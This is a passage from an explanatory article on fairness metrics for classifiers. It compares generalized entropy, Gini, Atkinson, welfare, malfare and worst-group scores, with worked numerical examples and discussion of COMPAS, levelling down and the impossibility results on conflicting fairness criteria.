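| 2 | Half the average of (b / μ)² − 1 | Half the squared coefficient of variation |

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Speicher and colleagues use α = 2 in their experiments. With their benefit function, α = 0 is impractical because a single false negative, which has a benefit of 0, makes the index infinite. At α = 1, a person with no benefit adds nothing to the sum. If everyone has a benefit of 0, the mean is zero and the index is undefined for every α.

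The word "entropy" comes from information theory. If we treat each person's share of the total benefit as a probability, the Theil index is the highest possible entropy of those shares minus their actual entropy. Equal shares have the highest entropy, so they score zero. *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* (2026) uses the index to study how recommender systems divide exposure among providers of items, and relates it to measures from other fields. For a fixed number of providers, the generalized entropy index at α = 2 rises and falls with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to measure how much a few firms dominate a market.

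The index splits into two components. If group k has nₖ members and a mean benefit of μₖ, they are

between-group component = 1 / [α (α − 1)] × Σ (nₖ / n) × [(μₖ / μ)^α − 1]

within-group component = Σ (nₖ / n) × (μₖ / μ)^α × GE(α) inside group k

Here Σ is a sum over the groups. The between-group formula applies the original index to a population in which everyone has their group's mean benefit, so it accounts for group size.

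The weights in the within-group formula add up to 1 only when α is 0 or 1, as Jin and colleagues note. At α = 0 each group's weight is its share of the population, and at α = 1 it is the group's share of the total benefit. At α = 2 the weight grows with the square of the group's mean benefit. If two equally large groups have the same inequality inside them, the group that the model treats better on average then adds more to the score, though someone who worries most about badly treated groups might well want the opposite.

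### C1 and C2 again

The ten people from the earlier example have the following benefits. The columns headed "inside" give the index at α = 2 for each group by itself.

| Group | C1 benefits | C1 mean | C1 inside | C2 benefits | C2 mean | C2 inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g1 | 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0, 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| g2 | 1, 0, 2, 2 | 1.25 | 0.22 | 2, 0, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| g3 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0, 2, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

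Both classifiers have a mean benefit of 1 over all ten people. C1's squared benefits add up to 14, so its overall index is (14 − 10) / 20 = 0.200. C2's add up to 16, which gives (16 − 10) / 20 = 0.300.

To calculate C1's between-group component, we give the two members of g1 a benefit of 1, the four members of g2 a benefit of 1.25, and the four members of g3 a benefit of 0.75. The squares of these benefits add up to 10.5, so the component is (10.5 − 10) / 20 = 0.025. For the within-group component, g2 has a weight of 0.4 × 1.25² = 0.625 and g3 has a weight of 0.4 × 0.75² = 0.225. Multiplying these weights by the index inside each group gives 0.1375 and 0.0375. Group g1 adds nothing because its members have equal benefits.

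| | Between groups | Within groups | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0.025 | 0.175 | 0.200 |
| C2 | 0.000 | 0.300 | 0.300 |

C1 has the lower overall index, while C2 has the lower between-group component. (A diagram in Speicher and colleagues' paper swaps the 0s and 2s in C1's benefits. Since the mean benefit is 1, the totals come out the same.)

C2's perfect result between groups is hard to accept as evidence of fairness. It classifies both members of g1 wrongly, refusing the one who deserves the favourable outcome and accepting the one who does not. Their benefits of 0 and 2 average to 1, the same as if C2 had classified both correctly. The errors in the other two groups cancel in the same way.

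This happens because, with this benefit function, a group's mean benefit is always 1 plus its selection rate minus its base rate. The between-group component is zero whenever that difference is the same for every group, as it is in C2, where each group's selection rate equals its base rate. The component therefore measures whether each group gets the right number of favourable outcomes, but not whether the right people get them. Jin and colleagues propose a stricter condition, equal prediction, which requires every group to have the same share of false positives and the same share of false negatives. A model that meets this condition always has a between-group component of zero, but a model can also have a component of zero without meeting it, as C2 does.

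The component also isn't always zero when the groups have equal error rates. Suppose a model has false positive and false negative rates of 20% in two groups with base rates of 50% and 25%. In the group with the higher base rate, 10% of members are false positives and 10% are false negatives, so the mean benefit is 1. In the other group, the shares are 15% and 5%, so the mean is 1.10. An auditor who wants to test for equal error rates should instead use the benefit definitions that correspond to those rates.

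The between-group result reverses when the benefits are defined for equal selection rates. C1 selects half of each group and scores 0, while C2 scores 0.10. The overall index is 0.5 for both classifiers because both select five people out of ten. When every benefit is either 0 or 1, the overall index depends only on the mean benefit, so versions of the index with such benefits are useful only for comparing groups.

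Speicher and colleagues use an example to show why group size matters. Of the people with true label 0, 70% belong to group A and 30% to group B. One classifier has a false positive rate of 0.8 in A and 0.6 in B, and another has 0.6 in A and 0.8 in B. The gap between groups is 0.2 for both classifiers, but the between-group index is 0.06 for the first, which has its higher rate in the larger group, and 0.04 for the second. The calculation counts a true negative as 1 and a false positive as 0, and the ranking would reverse if these values were swapped.

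### Why this index and not the Gini index

A theorem from economics justifies the choice of generalized entropy. Under fairly weak conditions, *The Class of Additively Decomposable Inequality Measures* (Shorrocks, 1980) derives every inequality index that is a weighted sum of the inequality within groups plus a term for the differences between group means. The indices that do not depend on the overall level of income form a one-parameter family, the generalized entropy index.

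Speicher and colleagues describe the result as showing that this is the only differentiable family that satisfies population and scale invariance. Their description omits decomposability, the condition in the theorem that does the most to exclude other measures. The Atkinson indices, for example, are also smooth and satisfy both kinds of invariance. The World Bank textbook *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* explains that they are transformations of generalized entropy measures but do not split into a simple sum.

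Even if an analyst doesn't need between-group and within-group inequality to add up exactly to the total, there is little room to choose a different ranking. In *Inequality Decomposition by Population Subgroups*, Shorrocks (1984) required only that overall inequality can be calculated from each group's size, mean and inequality. He found that any such index must be a monotonic transformation of a decomposable one, so the two rank populations in the same order. These theorems are a good reason to use the family to separate inequality between groups from inequality within them. They don't determine which α or which benefits to choose.

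The best-known inequality index, the Gini index, is outside the family. It adds up the absolute differences in benefit between all pairs of people, counting each pair twice, and divides by 2n²μ. C1 scores 0.32 and C2 scores 0.42. For C2, pairs within the same group contribute 0.14 and pairs from different groups contribute 0.28. But C2's groups all have the same mean benefit, so the inequality between group means is zero, and the 0.28 fits neither the within-group nor the between-group component.

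Economists call this remainder the overlap term. According to the World Bank textbook, it disappears when the groups' incomes do not overlap, for example when the richest member of one group is poorer than the poorest member of the other. Benefits of 0, 1 and 2 will nearly always overlap between groups. The textbook adds that the overall Gini index may not rise when inequality rises inside one group, even if every group's size and mean stay the same and inequality falls in no other group.

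Even a decomposable index needs the right weights. Komarova (2026), in *Understanding Classical Decomposability of Inequality Measures*, gives an example with incomes of $0, $46,500 and $43,500, where the first two people form one group and the third is alone. The third person earns nearly twice the other group's mean. But if an analyst uses the Theil index and weights the inequality within each group by the group's share of the population instead of its share of total income, the remainder attributed to inequality between groups is negative.

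*Subgroup Decomposition of the Gini Coefficient* (Heikkuri and Schief, January 2026) splits the Gini index into within-group and between-group terms with no remainder. It starts from a different set of axioms and proves that only one decomposition satisfies them. The between-group term depends on more than the group means. Komarova works out the formula for three people, which can be applied to a group with benefits of 0 and 2 and a single person with a benefit of 1. The means are equal, so the between-group component of generalized entropy is zero. The Gini index is 0.44, half of it within groups and half between them. In this case the new decomposition detects the kind of cancelling errors that give C2 its perfect between-group score. The result was not available to Speicher and colleagues, but it weakens the argument that splitting inequality into two components requires generalized entropy.

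### The index as a count of errors

With benefits of 0, 1 and 2, we can calculate the overall index at α = 2 without looking at individuals. Let f be the share of all people who are false positives and g the share who are false negatives. The mean benefit is

2f + (1 − f − g) = 1 + f − g

and the mean of the squared benefits is

4f + (1 − f − g) = 1 + 3f − g

Dividing the mean square by the square of the mean, subtracting 1 and halving the result gives

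GE(2) = ½ [(1 + 3f − g) / (1 + f − g)² − 1]

C1 has two false positives and two false negatives among ten people, so f and g are both 0.2 and the index is ½ × (1.4 − 1) = 0.2. Whenever f and g are equal, the denominator is 1 and the index is exactly half the error rate. For C1 and C2, the overall index therefore contains the same information as a count of their mistakes, which is four for C1 and six for C2.

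The difference f − g equals the selection rate minus the base rate. If two models judge the same people and select the same number of them, they therefore have the same mean benefit, and the model with more errors always has the higher index. This holds for every α because each extra pair of errors moves one unit of benefit from one correctly classified person to another, and by the transfer principle, the index must then rise. When a developer compares hiring models that let the same number of applicants through, the overall index adds nothing about discrimination beyond what the error rate already showed, and any new information is in the index's components.

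When models select different numbers of people, the kind of error matters.

| Share of people misclassified | Index if all are false positives | Index if all are false negatives |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.037 | 0.056 |
| 20% | 0.056 | 0.125 |
| 50% | 0.056 | 0.500 |
| 90% | 0.012 | 4.500 |

False negatives raise the index at an increasing rate, because the benefit goes to fewer and fewer people. False positives alone can raise it to at most 0.0625, when they make up a third of the population. Beyond that point, more false positives lower the index, because a benefit of 2 is becoming the norm.

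A lecture example by Speicher and colleagues shows the effect with two classifiers and eleven people. In a group of seven, each classifier wrongly accepts one person and wrongly refuses another. The other group has four members, two of whom deserve the favourable outcome. One classifier refuses all four and the other accepts all four, so each makes four mistakes in total. The index is 0.25 for the classifier that refuses all four and 0.12 for the one that accepts them.

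Many people would agree that wrongly detaining a defendant is worse than wrongly releasing one. The benefit function is harder to defend for loans. It assigns the highest benefit to applicants who get a loan and later default, although they may end up with debts they cannot pay and a damaged credit record.

### Fairness and accuracy

A perfectly accurate model gives everyone a benefit of 1, so its index is zero. Speicher and colleagues prove that the reverse nearly holds as well: a model with an index of zero exists only if a model with no errors exists. They assume that for every available model, the model that reverses all its decisions is also available. If everyone has the same benefit and that benefit is 1, all the decisions are correct. If it is 2, all of them are wrong, and reversing them gives a perfect model. (The proposition as printed mentions zero unfairness on both sides, but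 the proof makes clear that one side should be zero error.)

Maximizing accuracy no longer minimizes the index once the model can make mistakes. Suppose 100 applicants look identical to a model and 10 of them deserve a loan. The most accurate policy is to refuse all of them, which is right 90% of the time. Speicher and colleagues show in general that another policy must have a lower index. With these numbers, their proof goes as follows.

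1. Refusing everyone gives 10 people a benefit of 0 and 90 people a benefit of 1. The index is 0.056.
2. Doubling all the benefits gives 10 people 0 and 90 people 2. By scale invariance, the index is still 0.056.
3. Taking one unit from 9 of the people with 2 and giving it to 9 of the people with 0 leaves 1 person with 0, 18 people with 1 and 81 people with 2. By the transfer principle the index must fall, and it falls to 0.028.
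4. A lottery that accepts each applicant with a probability of 90% produces this same distribution on average.

The lottery halves the index, though its decisions are correct for only 18 of 100 applicants. The argument uses only scale invariance, population invariance and the transfer principle, so it also applies to the Gini index. It works whenever the model cannot distinguish among a group of applicants, of whom some but fewer than half deserve the favourable outcome.

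Accepting everyone is better still on the index at α = 2. Ten people then have a benefit of 1 and ninety have 2, so the index is 0.012, while accuracy is only 10%. Speicher and colleagues point out that the loss of accuracy has no limit, because refusing everyone becomes more accurate as the share of deserving applicants shrinks. The closed form shows that accepting everyone gives an index less than a quarter of the one for refusing everyone, whatever the share of deserving applicants, as long as there are some of each kind.

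A bank that starts by accepting all 100 applicants can even raise its index by correcting mistakes. If it refuses ten of the undeserving applicants, its accuracy doubles to 20%, but the index also doubles, from 0.012 to 0.025, because those ten people now have a benefit of 1 while most applicants have 2.

More information can have the same effect on a much better model. Speicher and colleagues show this with a new feature that splits a population in two. To illustrate, suppose that 90 of 100 applicants deserve a loan and the bank accepts everyone, which gives an index of 0.037. A new feature then identifies ten applicants of whom only four deserve a loan. The most accurate policy is now to refuse those ten. The bank makes eight mistakes instead of ten, but four of them are false negatives, and the index rises to 0.040.

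Speicher and colleagues tested how far this conflict appears in real data. They used the Adult dataset, which has 44,434 people after the smallest racial groups are removed, to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. They used the COMPAS dataset, which has 5,786 defendants, to predict who will not commit a crime within two years. About 25% of people in Adult and 55% in COMPAS have true label 1. On each dataset they trained logistic regression, support vector machine and random forest classifiers. They averaged the results over ten random splits of the data, each with 70% for training and 30% for testing.

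Each classifier estimated how likely each person was to have true label 1. The researchers ranked people by this estimate and refused a growing share of them, starting from the bottom. They did the same with an "oracle" that used everyone's true label. With the oracle, accuracy was highest and the index was zero when they had refused 75% of people in Adult or 45% in COMPAS. With the real classifiers, accuracy rose and then fell as they refused more people, but the index was lowest when they refused nobody and kept rising from there.

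The closed form gives the values at the two ends of these curves. On COMPAS, accepting everyone scores about 0.06 and refusing everyone scores about 0.61. On Adult, the scores are about 0.03 and 0.17. The trained classifiers had the following results on COMPAS.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Overall index |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 67% | 0.151 |
| Logistic regression | 66% | 0.145 |
| Random forest | 65% | 0.134 |

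The least accurate of the three classifiers has the lowest index, and rating every defendant low-risk would give an index less than half that of any of them. The closed form implies that the share of defendants the random forest rated low-risk was about 12 percentage points higher than the share who deserved that rating, compared with about 4 points for the support vector machine. The random forest scores better because it is more lenient, not because it sorts defendants better.

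These results are a serious problem for choosing a model by the overall index alone. Speicher and colleagues reduce the problem by looking for the lowest index among models that reach a required level of accuracy. This rules out a model that accepts everyone if it is too inaccurate, but among models of similar accuracy the index still favours the more lenient one.

### Use in software

Several widely available toolkits include the index. IBM released one of them, AIF360, with the paper *AI Fairness 360* (2018), partly to help companies use algorithms from fairness research. Its documentation gives the benefit function of Speicher and colleagues and a default α of 2. A separate function calculates the between-group component. If the user names a privileged group, this function compares that group with everyone else; otherwise, it compares all the groups. Fidelity, an investment company, offers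 the same index and benefit function in its Jurity library, and its *About Algorithmic Fairness* lists the Theil index as a further metric.

Amazon included the index in SageMaker Clarify, a tool for checking models that is no longer open to new customers. Amazon Web Services' *Generalized entropy (GE)* fixes α at 2 and gives the range of scores as 0 to 0.5. The upper limit is wrong, because a model that refuses everyone scores above 0.5 whenever more than half of them deserve the favourable outcome, as in COMPAS. A user who relied on that range could mistake a correct score for a software error.

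The standard function in AIF360 takes only the true and predicted labels, so it returns the same number whether a model's mistakes are spread evenly across groups or all fall on one group. An auditor looking for discrimination therefore also has to run the between-group function.

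## Third view: measure how well off people are, starting with the worst off

Gap measures and inequality indices are both zero whenever a model treats everyone equally, even if it treats everyone badly. Suppose one model gives each of four people a benefit of 0.5, while another gives them 1, 1, 1 and 0.9. The generalized entropy index at α = 2 is 0 for the first model and about 0.001 for the second, so the first is fairer by this measure. Yet all four people are better off under the second model, and even the one who gets the least receives 0.9 instead of 0.5.

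The index doesn't capture this because its formula divides every benefit by the mean. Supporters of the third view would instead use a welfare function, which scores benefits by how large they are as well as how evenly they are distributed, and gives extra weight to people who have little.

### Choosing a model behind a veil of ignorance

The philosopher John Rawls proposed judging political arrangements from behind a "veil of ignorance", as if you did not know what your position in society would be. Heidari and colleagues apply this test to models. A developer imagines being one of the people subject to the model's decisions, without knowing which one, and looks for the model that would be best from that position.

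They assume that a person in this position would be cautious and would value extra benefit more when they have little. They therefore convert each person's benefit b into a utility of b^α, with α between 0 and 1, and take the average:

welfare = average of b^α

At α = 0.5, raising a person's benefit from 0 to 1 adds 1 to their utility, while raising it from 1 to 2 adds only 0.41. A lower α represents more caution. In the paper's main example, four models each judge five people.

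| Model | Benefits | Mean benefit | Inequality index (α = 2) | Welfare (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 for everyone | 0.80 | 0 | 0.894 |
| B | 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.2 | 0.80 | 0.047 | 0.884 |
| C | 1 for everyone | 1.00 | 0 | 1.000 |
| D | 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1, 1.3 | 1.00 | 0.016 | 0.996 |

The two scores rank A and D differently. A has no inequality, but four of the five people gain at least 0.1 by moving from A to D, and the fifth loses 0.02. Heidari and colleagues call D the less risky choice, which is odd because A guarantees 0.8. A better argument for D is that even a cautious person would accept a one-in-five chance of losing 0.02 for a four-in-five chance of gaining 0.1 or more.

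Welfare functions satisfy some of the same axioms as inequality indices, including the transfer principle. They also satisfy two axioms that inequality indices do not. Monotonicity requires welfare to rise when people become better off. Independence of unconcerned individuals means a comparison of two models does not depend on people who get the same benefit from both. Raising one person's benefit from 1 to 2 therefore always raises welfare. The same change raises an inequality index if everyone else has 1, and lowers it if everyone else has 2.

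No welfare score represents perfect fairness, so the scores are useful only for comparing models. They also cannot replace accuracy, because whenever a false positive has a higher benefit than a correct refusal, a model that accepts everyone has the highest welfare, even if a perfectly accurate model is available. Heidari and colleagues therefore look for the most accurate model whose welfare is above a chosen minimum.

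### The Atkinson index

A welfare function can also produce an inequality index. The economist Anthony Atkinson proposed the best-known example in 1970. His index uses the equally distributed equivalent, which is the benefit that would give the same welfare if everyone had it. For model B at α = 0.5, this is 0.884² ≈ 0.78. Someone behind the veil would accept 0.78 for certain in place of B's uncertain benefits, although those average 0.8. The Atkinson index is the share of the mean benefit that this person would give up:

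Atkinson index = 1 − (average of b^α)^(1/α) / μ

It is about 0.023 for model B and 0.008 for model D. Economists usually write the formula with β = 1 − α, so that a higher β means more aversion to inequality.

Heidari and colleagues prove that when two models have the same mean benefit, the one with higher welfare has the lower Atkinson index. They also prove that for any α between 0 and 1, the Atkinson index and the generalized entropy index rank all distributions in the same order, even when the means differ. The second and third views can therefore give the same ranking when models give the same total benefit, and the dispute is about models that give different totals.

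The proof does not cover α = 2, the default in AIF360. But when benefits are 0, 1 and 2, and models accept the same number of applicants from the same pool, the index ranks the models by their number of errors for any α. Welfare gives the same ranking.

### Power means, welfare and malfare

The equally distributed equivalent is an example of a power mean. Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, applies power means to groups. If group k has the value Sₖ, such as its average benefit, and a weight wₖ, such as its share of the population, then

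power mean = (Σ wₖ × Sₖ^p)^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the ordinary weighted average, and at p = 0 it is the geometric mean. As p increases, the result moves away from the smallest value and toward the largest.

Cousins starts from the usual axioms for welfare functions and adds two. Multiplying every value by some number must multiply the score by that number, and the score must be 1 if every value is 1. Only power means satisfy all of these axioms. The score then has the same units as the values, so if every group has an error rate of 10%, the score is also 10%. The transfer principle limits the exponent p to 1 or less, since with a higher p, inequality would raise the score.

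Developers usually train models to minimize something bad, such as errors. For this purpose, Cousins defines malfare, a power mean of harms with p of at least 1, so that the largest harms count most. Minimizing malfare can lead to a different choice of model than maximizing welfare. Suppose one model has error rates of 0% and 20% in two equally weighted groups, and another has 12% in both. Malfare at p = 2 is 0.141 for the first model and 0.120 for the second, so the second is better by this measure. But if welfare is the geometric mean of the groups' accuracies, it is 0.894 for the first model and 0.880 for the second, so the first is better.

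Malfare is also easier to estimate from a sample. If the estimated harm to every group is within 0.05 of its true value, the estimated malfare is too, for any p of at least 1. With random samples of 1,000 people from each of two groups, Cousins's bound implies a 95% probability that the estimated malfare of a given model's error rates is within 0.047 of the true value.

Welfare can be much harder to estimate. Suppose two groups have equal weight, and everyone in the first gets the favourable outcome but only 1% of the second does. The geometric mean of the two rates is 0.1. A sample of 100 people from the second group has a 37% chance of including nobody with the favourable outcome, which would make the estimate 0. If the groups can have unequal weights, there is no limit to how large a sample may be needed. This problem affects scores that combine group averages. The welfare score of Heidari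 and colleagues avoids it by averaging over individuals.

Cousins argues that inequality indices are also hard to estimate. The evidence for this is weaker, because earlier work describes how the estimates behave in very large samples but gives no guarantee for a sample of a given size.

### Worst-group scores

Malfare approaches the harm to the worst-off group as p grows without limit, and welfare approaches the benefit of the worst-off group as p falls without limit. These are called worst-group scores, or minimax scores because the developer tries to minimize the maximum harm. The classifiers C1 and C2 from the ten-person example illustrate these limits. C1 has error rates of 0, 0.75 and 0.25 in groups g1, g2 and g3, and C2 has 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The groups' weights are their population shares of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4.

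| | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|
| Malfare at p = 1 (overall error rate) | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Malfare at p = 2 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Malfare at p = 10 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Worst group's error rate | 0.75 | 1.00 |

C1 is better at every p, although it has the larger gap in accuracy between groups.

Group weights no longer matter in the limit. C2's worst-group score depends entirely on g1, which has two members. Changes in any group that is not the worst off also don't affect the score. If one model has accuracies of 70% and 71% in two groups and another has 69% and 99%, the first scores one percentage point higher.

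In an experiment on the Adult income data, Cousins trained support vector machines to minimize malfare across five racial groups, raising p from 1 to 32. As p rose, losses on the training data generally rose for white and Asian-Pacific Islander people and fell for the other groups. Losses for Black people, who made up 9.6% of the data, fell most at first. Losses for Native Americans, who made up less than 1%, fell sharply only at higher values of p. But the models increasingly overfitted to the small groups, so they did better on the training data than on new data.

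Applying the limit to individuals works badly for yes-or-no decisions. With benefits of 0, 1 and 2, any model that wrongly refuses one person has a minimum benefit of 0, so nearly all models tie. The limit can also reverse the judgement that motivated the welfare approach. The worst-off person gets 0.80 under model A and 0.78 under model D, so the limit ranks A higher, although D has the higher power mean until p falls to about −64. Rawls gave priority to the worst off, but supporters of the third view still have to decide how much priority to give them.

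### Levelling down

Philosophers call it levelling down when someone achieves equality by making some people worse off and nobody better off. The objection to equality scores matters most in practice if developers do make people worse off when they reduce gaps.

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) illustrates this with an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer. To put numbers on the example, suppose the system identifies 80% of the white patients who will develop cancer but only 60% of the Black patients who will. The developer relabels the least certain "low risk" Black patients as high risk, which raises the share identified to 70% but causes more false alarms. If going further would reduce accuracy too much, the developer can still close the gap by relabelling white patients as low risk until the system identifies only 70% of white cases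 too. This second change makes the system miss 100 more of every 1,000 white patients who will develop cancer, and it benefits no Black patients.

Fairness methods can produce such results because a condition of equal rates doesn't specify how high the rates should be. Developers usually pick the most accurate model that meets the condition. According to Mittelstadt and colleagues, meeting it with the least loss of accuracy means changing the least certain decisions in both groups, in favour of the disadvantaged group and against the advantaged one.

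The researchers ran example code from two toolkits, Fairlearn and AIF360, and found this pattern in both. The disadvantaged groups gained, so the runs do not show levelling down in the strict sense, and the researchers concede that they cannot tell whether the losses were necessary. They blame the pattern partly on the habit of reporting only the gap. A fall in the gap from 0.20 to 0.05 could mean that one group gained 15 points or that the other lost 15. They accept gap measures as a warning sign but object to using them to choose a model, and propose requiring a minimum rate for every group instead.

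Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, also argue mathematically that narrowing the gap between two groups can hurt both. They studied support vector machines that must keep a stand-in for the gap below a limit, and measured each group's welfare by its selection rate. They proved that from any limit above zero, some tightening makes neither group better off, and that from some limits, a tightening makes both groups worse off. For example, selection rates of 60% and 45% might become 40% and 38%. A developer who always prefers the smaller gap would then choose the model that is worse for both groups. The theorems show that this can happen but not how often. Measuring welfare by selection rate also means counting every favourable outcome as a gain, even a loan to someone who will default.

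The experimental evidence depends on the type of data. In computer vision, Zietlow and colleagues (2022) found that most fairness methods narrowed gaps by lowering performance for every group. In *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025), Chen, Li and colleagues tested whether the same happens with tabular data, such as bank and court records. They applied eight methods to 44 tasks, built from five datasets and four types of model. They repeated each combination of method and task 20 times with different random splits of the data, then tested whether each group's results had changed significantly. Of the 44 tasks, 32 involved a single protected attribute, which gave 256 cases across the eight methods.

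| Change in selection rate | Significant rise | No significant change | Significant fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged group | 19 | 104 | 133 |
| Unprivileged group | 164 | 84 | 8 |

The unprivileged group usually gained and the privileged group often lost, so this was redistribution rather than levelling down. The pattern was similar in the 12 tasks that combined two protected attributes. Chen and colleagues suggest that vision models under fairness constraints fit their training data almost perfectly and then do worse on new data, whereas the models for tabular data behaved similarly on training and new data.

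They describe the result as zero-sum, but gains and losses did not cancel exactly. One method lowered the privileged group's selection rate by 2.4 percentage points on average and raised the unprivileged group's by 4.4. Some individual cases may also have involved levelling down, since the unprivileged group made no significant gain in 92 of the 256.

In the study's last experiment, which is the most relevant to choosing a score, Chen and colleagues applied MirrorFair, the method they considered best, to the unprivileged group only and kept the original decisions for everyone else. Compared with applying it to both groups, this gave the privileged group a significantly higher selection rate in 19 of the 32 tasks and left the unprivileged group's rate essentially unchanged. But the gap in selection rates was significantly wider in 16 tasks and narrower in one. A developer choosing by the gap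 would therefore often reject the version that took nothing away from the privileged group. That version raised the overall selection rate by 3.3 percentage points, compared with 2.3 when the method was applied to both groups, so it may be impractical where places are limited.

A developer can also guard against levelling down before comparing gaps. *Fair Policy Targeting* (2020) warns that maximizing welfare under fairness constraints can harm both groups. Its method first finds the policies where neither group could do better without the other doing worse, then picks the fairest of them.

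### When welfare rises but a group falls behind

Critics of the third view reply that discrimination is about how people fare compared with others. As Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge, showing that discrimination has occurred requires such a comparison. US courts have repeatedly accepted levelling down as a response to discrimination, though EU law is less clear on the point. In *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971), the Supreme Court allowed Jackson, Mississippi, to close its public swimming pools instead of integrating them. A lawful practice may therefore get a low welfare score, and an unlawful one can get a high score.

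Suppose an employer can choose among three hiring models, each of which judges 100 women and 100 men. Being hired has a benefit of 1 and being refused a benefit of 0.

| Model | Women hired | Men hired | Welfare of individuals | Worst group's rate | Gap | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50 | 50 | 0.500 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Y | 55 | 90 | 0.725 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Z | 72 | 73 | 0.725 | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

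Moving from X to Y improves both the individual welfare score and the worst-group score, but it lowers the impact ratio from 1 to 0.61, far below the four-fifths guideline. The individual score is the same for Y and Z, because each hires 145 people and the formula does not depend on who they are.

The same problem arises when a model predicts a quantity such as a salary. Heidari and colleagues prove that if a linear model can predict every value perfectly, the best way to meet a higher minimum welfare is to add the same amount to everyone's prediction. At α = 0.5, raising the minimum from 1 to 1.1 adds 0.21 to each prediction. This increases everyone's benefit but leaves the difference between the groups' average predictions unchanged. In their experiment on crime data from 1,994 US communities, raising the minimum at first reduced the difference between mostly white communities and the rest,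 but raising it further increased the difference again.

Supporters of the third view can fairly object that replacing Y with X would be levelling down, since both women and men would lose jobs. They can't make that objection to replacing Y with Z, which hires as many people as Y with almost no gap. A worst-group score ranks Z above Y. With two groups, it always ranks two models in the same order as the gap does if both models hire the same total number of people and the same group is behind under both. When the number of places can change, the two measures can rank models differently, so a developer who wants to know whether women are falling behind men has to measure the gap as well.

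## Fourth view: report several measures and no overall score

A developer who measures both welfare and the gap between groups has two numbers and no rule for combining them. Supporters of the fourth view would keep the numbers separate and publish selection rates, error rates and other figures for each group side by side.

### Criteria that conflict

The dispute over COMPAS shows why one number may not be enough to judge whether a model discriminates. ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were much more likely than white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that the rating was equally reliable for both groups, because about the same share of Black and white defendants rated high-risk went on to reoffend. Chouldechova showed that both findings were correct, and that equal reliability in this sense made some gap in error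 rates between the groups unavoidable.

Her proof uses an equation that links a group's base rate, its two error rates and its precision (the share of selected people whose true label is 1). For a group of n people with base rate p, it takes three steps.

1. The group has np people with true label 1. The model selects all of them except the false negatives, so the number of true positives is np × (1 − false negative rate).
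2. Precision is true positives divided by everyone selected. The number of false positives is therefore the number of true positives × (1 − precision) / precision.
3. Dividing the false positives by the n(1 − p) people with true label 0 gives

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − false negative rate)

If two groups have the same precision and false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. In this example, precision is 0.8 and the false negative rate is 0.2 in both groups.

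| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 100 | 100 |
| Base rate | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| People with true label 1 | 50 | 25 |
| True positives | 40 | 20 |
| Everyone selected | 50 | 25 |
| False positives | 10 | 5 |
| People with true label 0 | 50 | 75 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.067 |

The developer cannot close this gap without creating another. Lowering group A's false positive rate to 0.067 at the same precision would require refusing 73% of its members with true label 1. Setting both error rates to 0.2 in both groups would reduce precision in group B to 0.57, because 15 of the 35 people selected would have true label 0.

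In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Chouldechova calculated what would happen if a high-risk rating were equally reliable for both races and non-reoffenders of both races were equally likely to receive one. COMPAS would have had to rate about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended as low-risk, compared with 28% in ProPublica's analysis. She suggests that it may be better, at least in some cases, to let the rating's reliability differ between groups, because even a small difference allows many more combinations of error rates.

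Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for models that estimate probabilities. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group with a score of 0.7, for example, 70% have true label 1.
- Balance for the positive class: people with true label 1 have the same average score in each group.
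- Balance for the negative class: people with true label 0 have the same average score in each group.

A model can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Let p be a group's base rate, y the average score of its members with true label 1, and x the average score of those with true label 0. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so py + (1 − p)x = p, or (1 − p)x = p(1 − y). For a base rate of 0.50 this gives x = 1 − y, and for a base rate of 0.25 it gives 3x = 1 − y. If x and y are the same in both groups, both equations hold only when x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction.

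Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a model that very nearly meets all three conditions must be close to one of these two special cases. The conflict can still be mild. If y is 0.7 in both groups and the base rates are 0.50 and 0.45, x is 0.30 in one group and 0.245 in the other, a difference that many people would tolerate. This fits Bell and colleagues' finding that many models can satisfy conflicting conditions within a small margin. The difference is larger when the base rates are further apart, and with base rates of 0.50 and 0.25, x is 0.30 and 0.10.

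Despite the theorems, a developer could still add up several gaps into an overall score and look for the lowest total, but would have to give each gap a weight. Equal precision means that a rating has the same meaning for everyone who gets it, while equal error rates mean that people who behave the same way have the same risk of a wrong rating. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that choosing between these is a choice between values, and that expressing the choice mathematically hides it from the people the model affects.

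### Whether a score measures discrimination

Jacobs and Wallach also ask whether such scores measure what they are named for. Researchers cannot directly observe fairness, intelligence or socioeconomic status. They infer them from things they can observe, and the inference depends on assumptions. Social scientists test these assumptions by asking whether a measurement is reliable, meaning that repeating it gives a similar result, and valid, meaning that it measures what it is meant to measure. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of validity, three of which expose weaknesses in discrimination scores.

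- Content validity: the score should cover everything that matters about the concept. Gaps in selection or error rates leave out whether people could contest a decision, and whether it helps to remedy past injustice.
- Convergent validity: the score should broadly agree with sound measures of the same thing. The gaps in selection rate and in accuracy rank the classifiers C1 and C2 in opposite orders.
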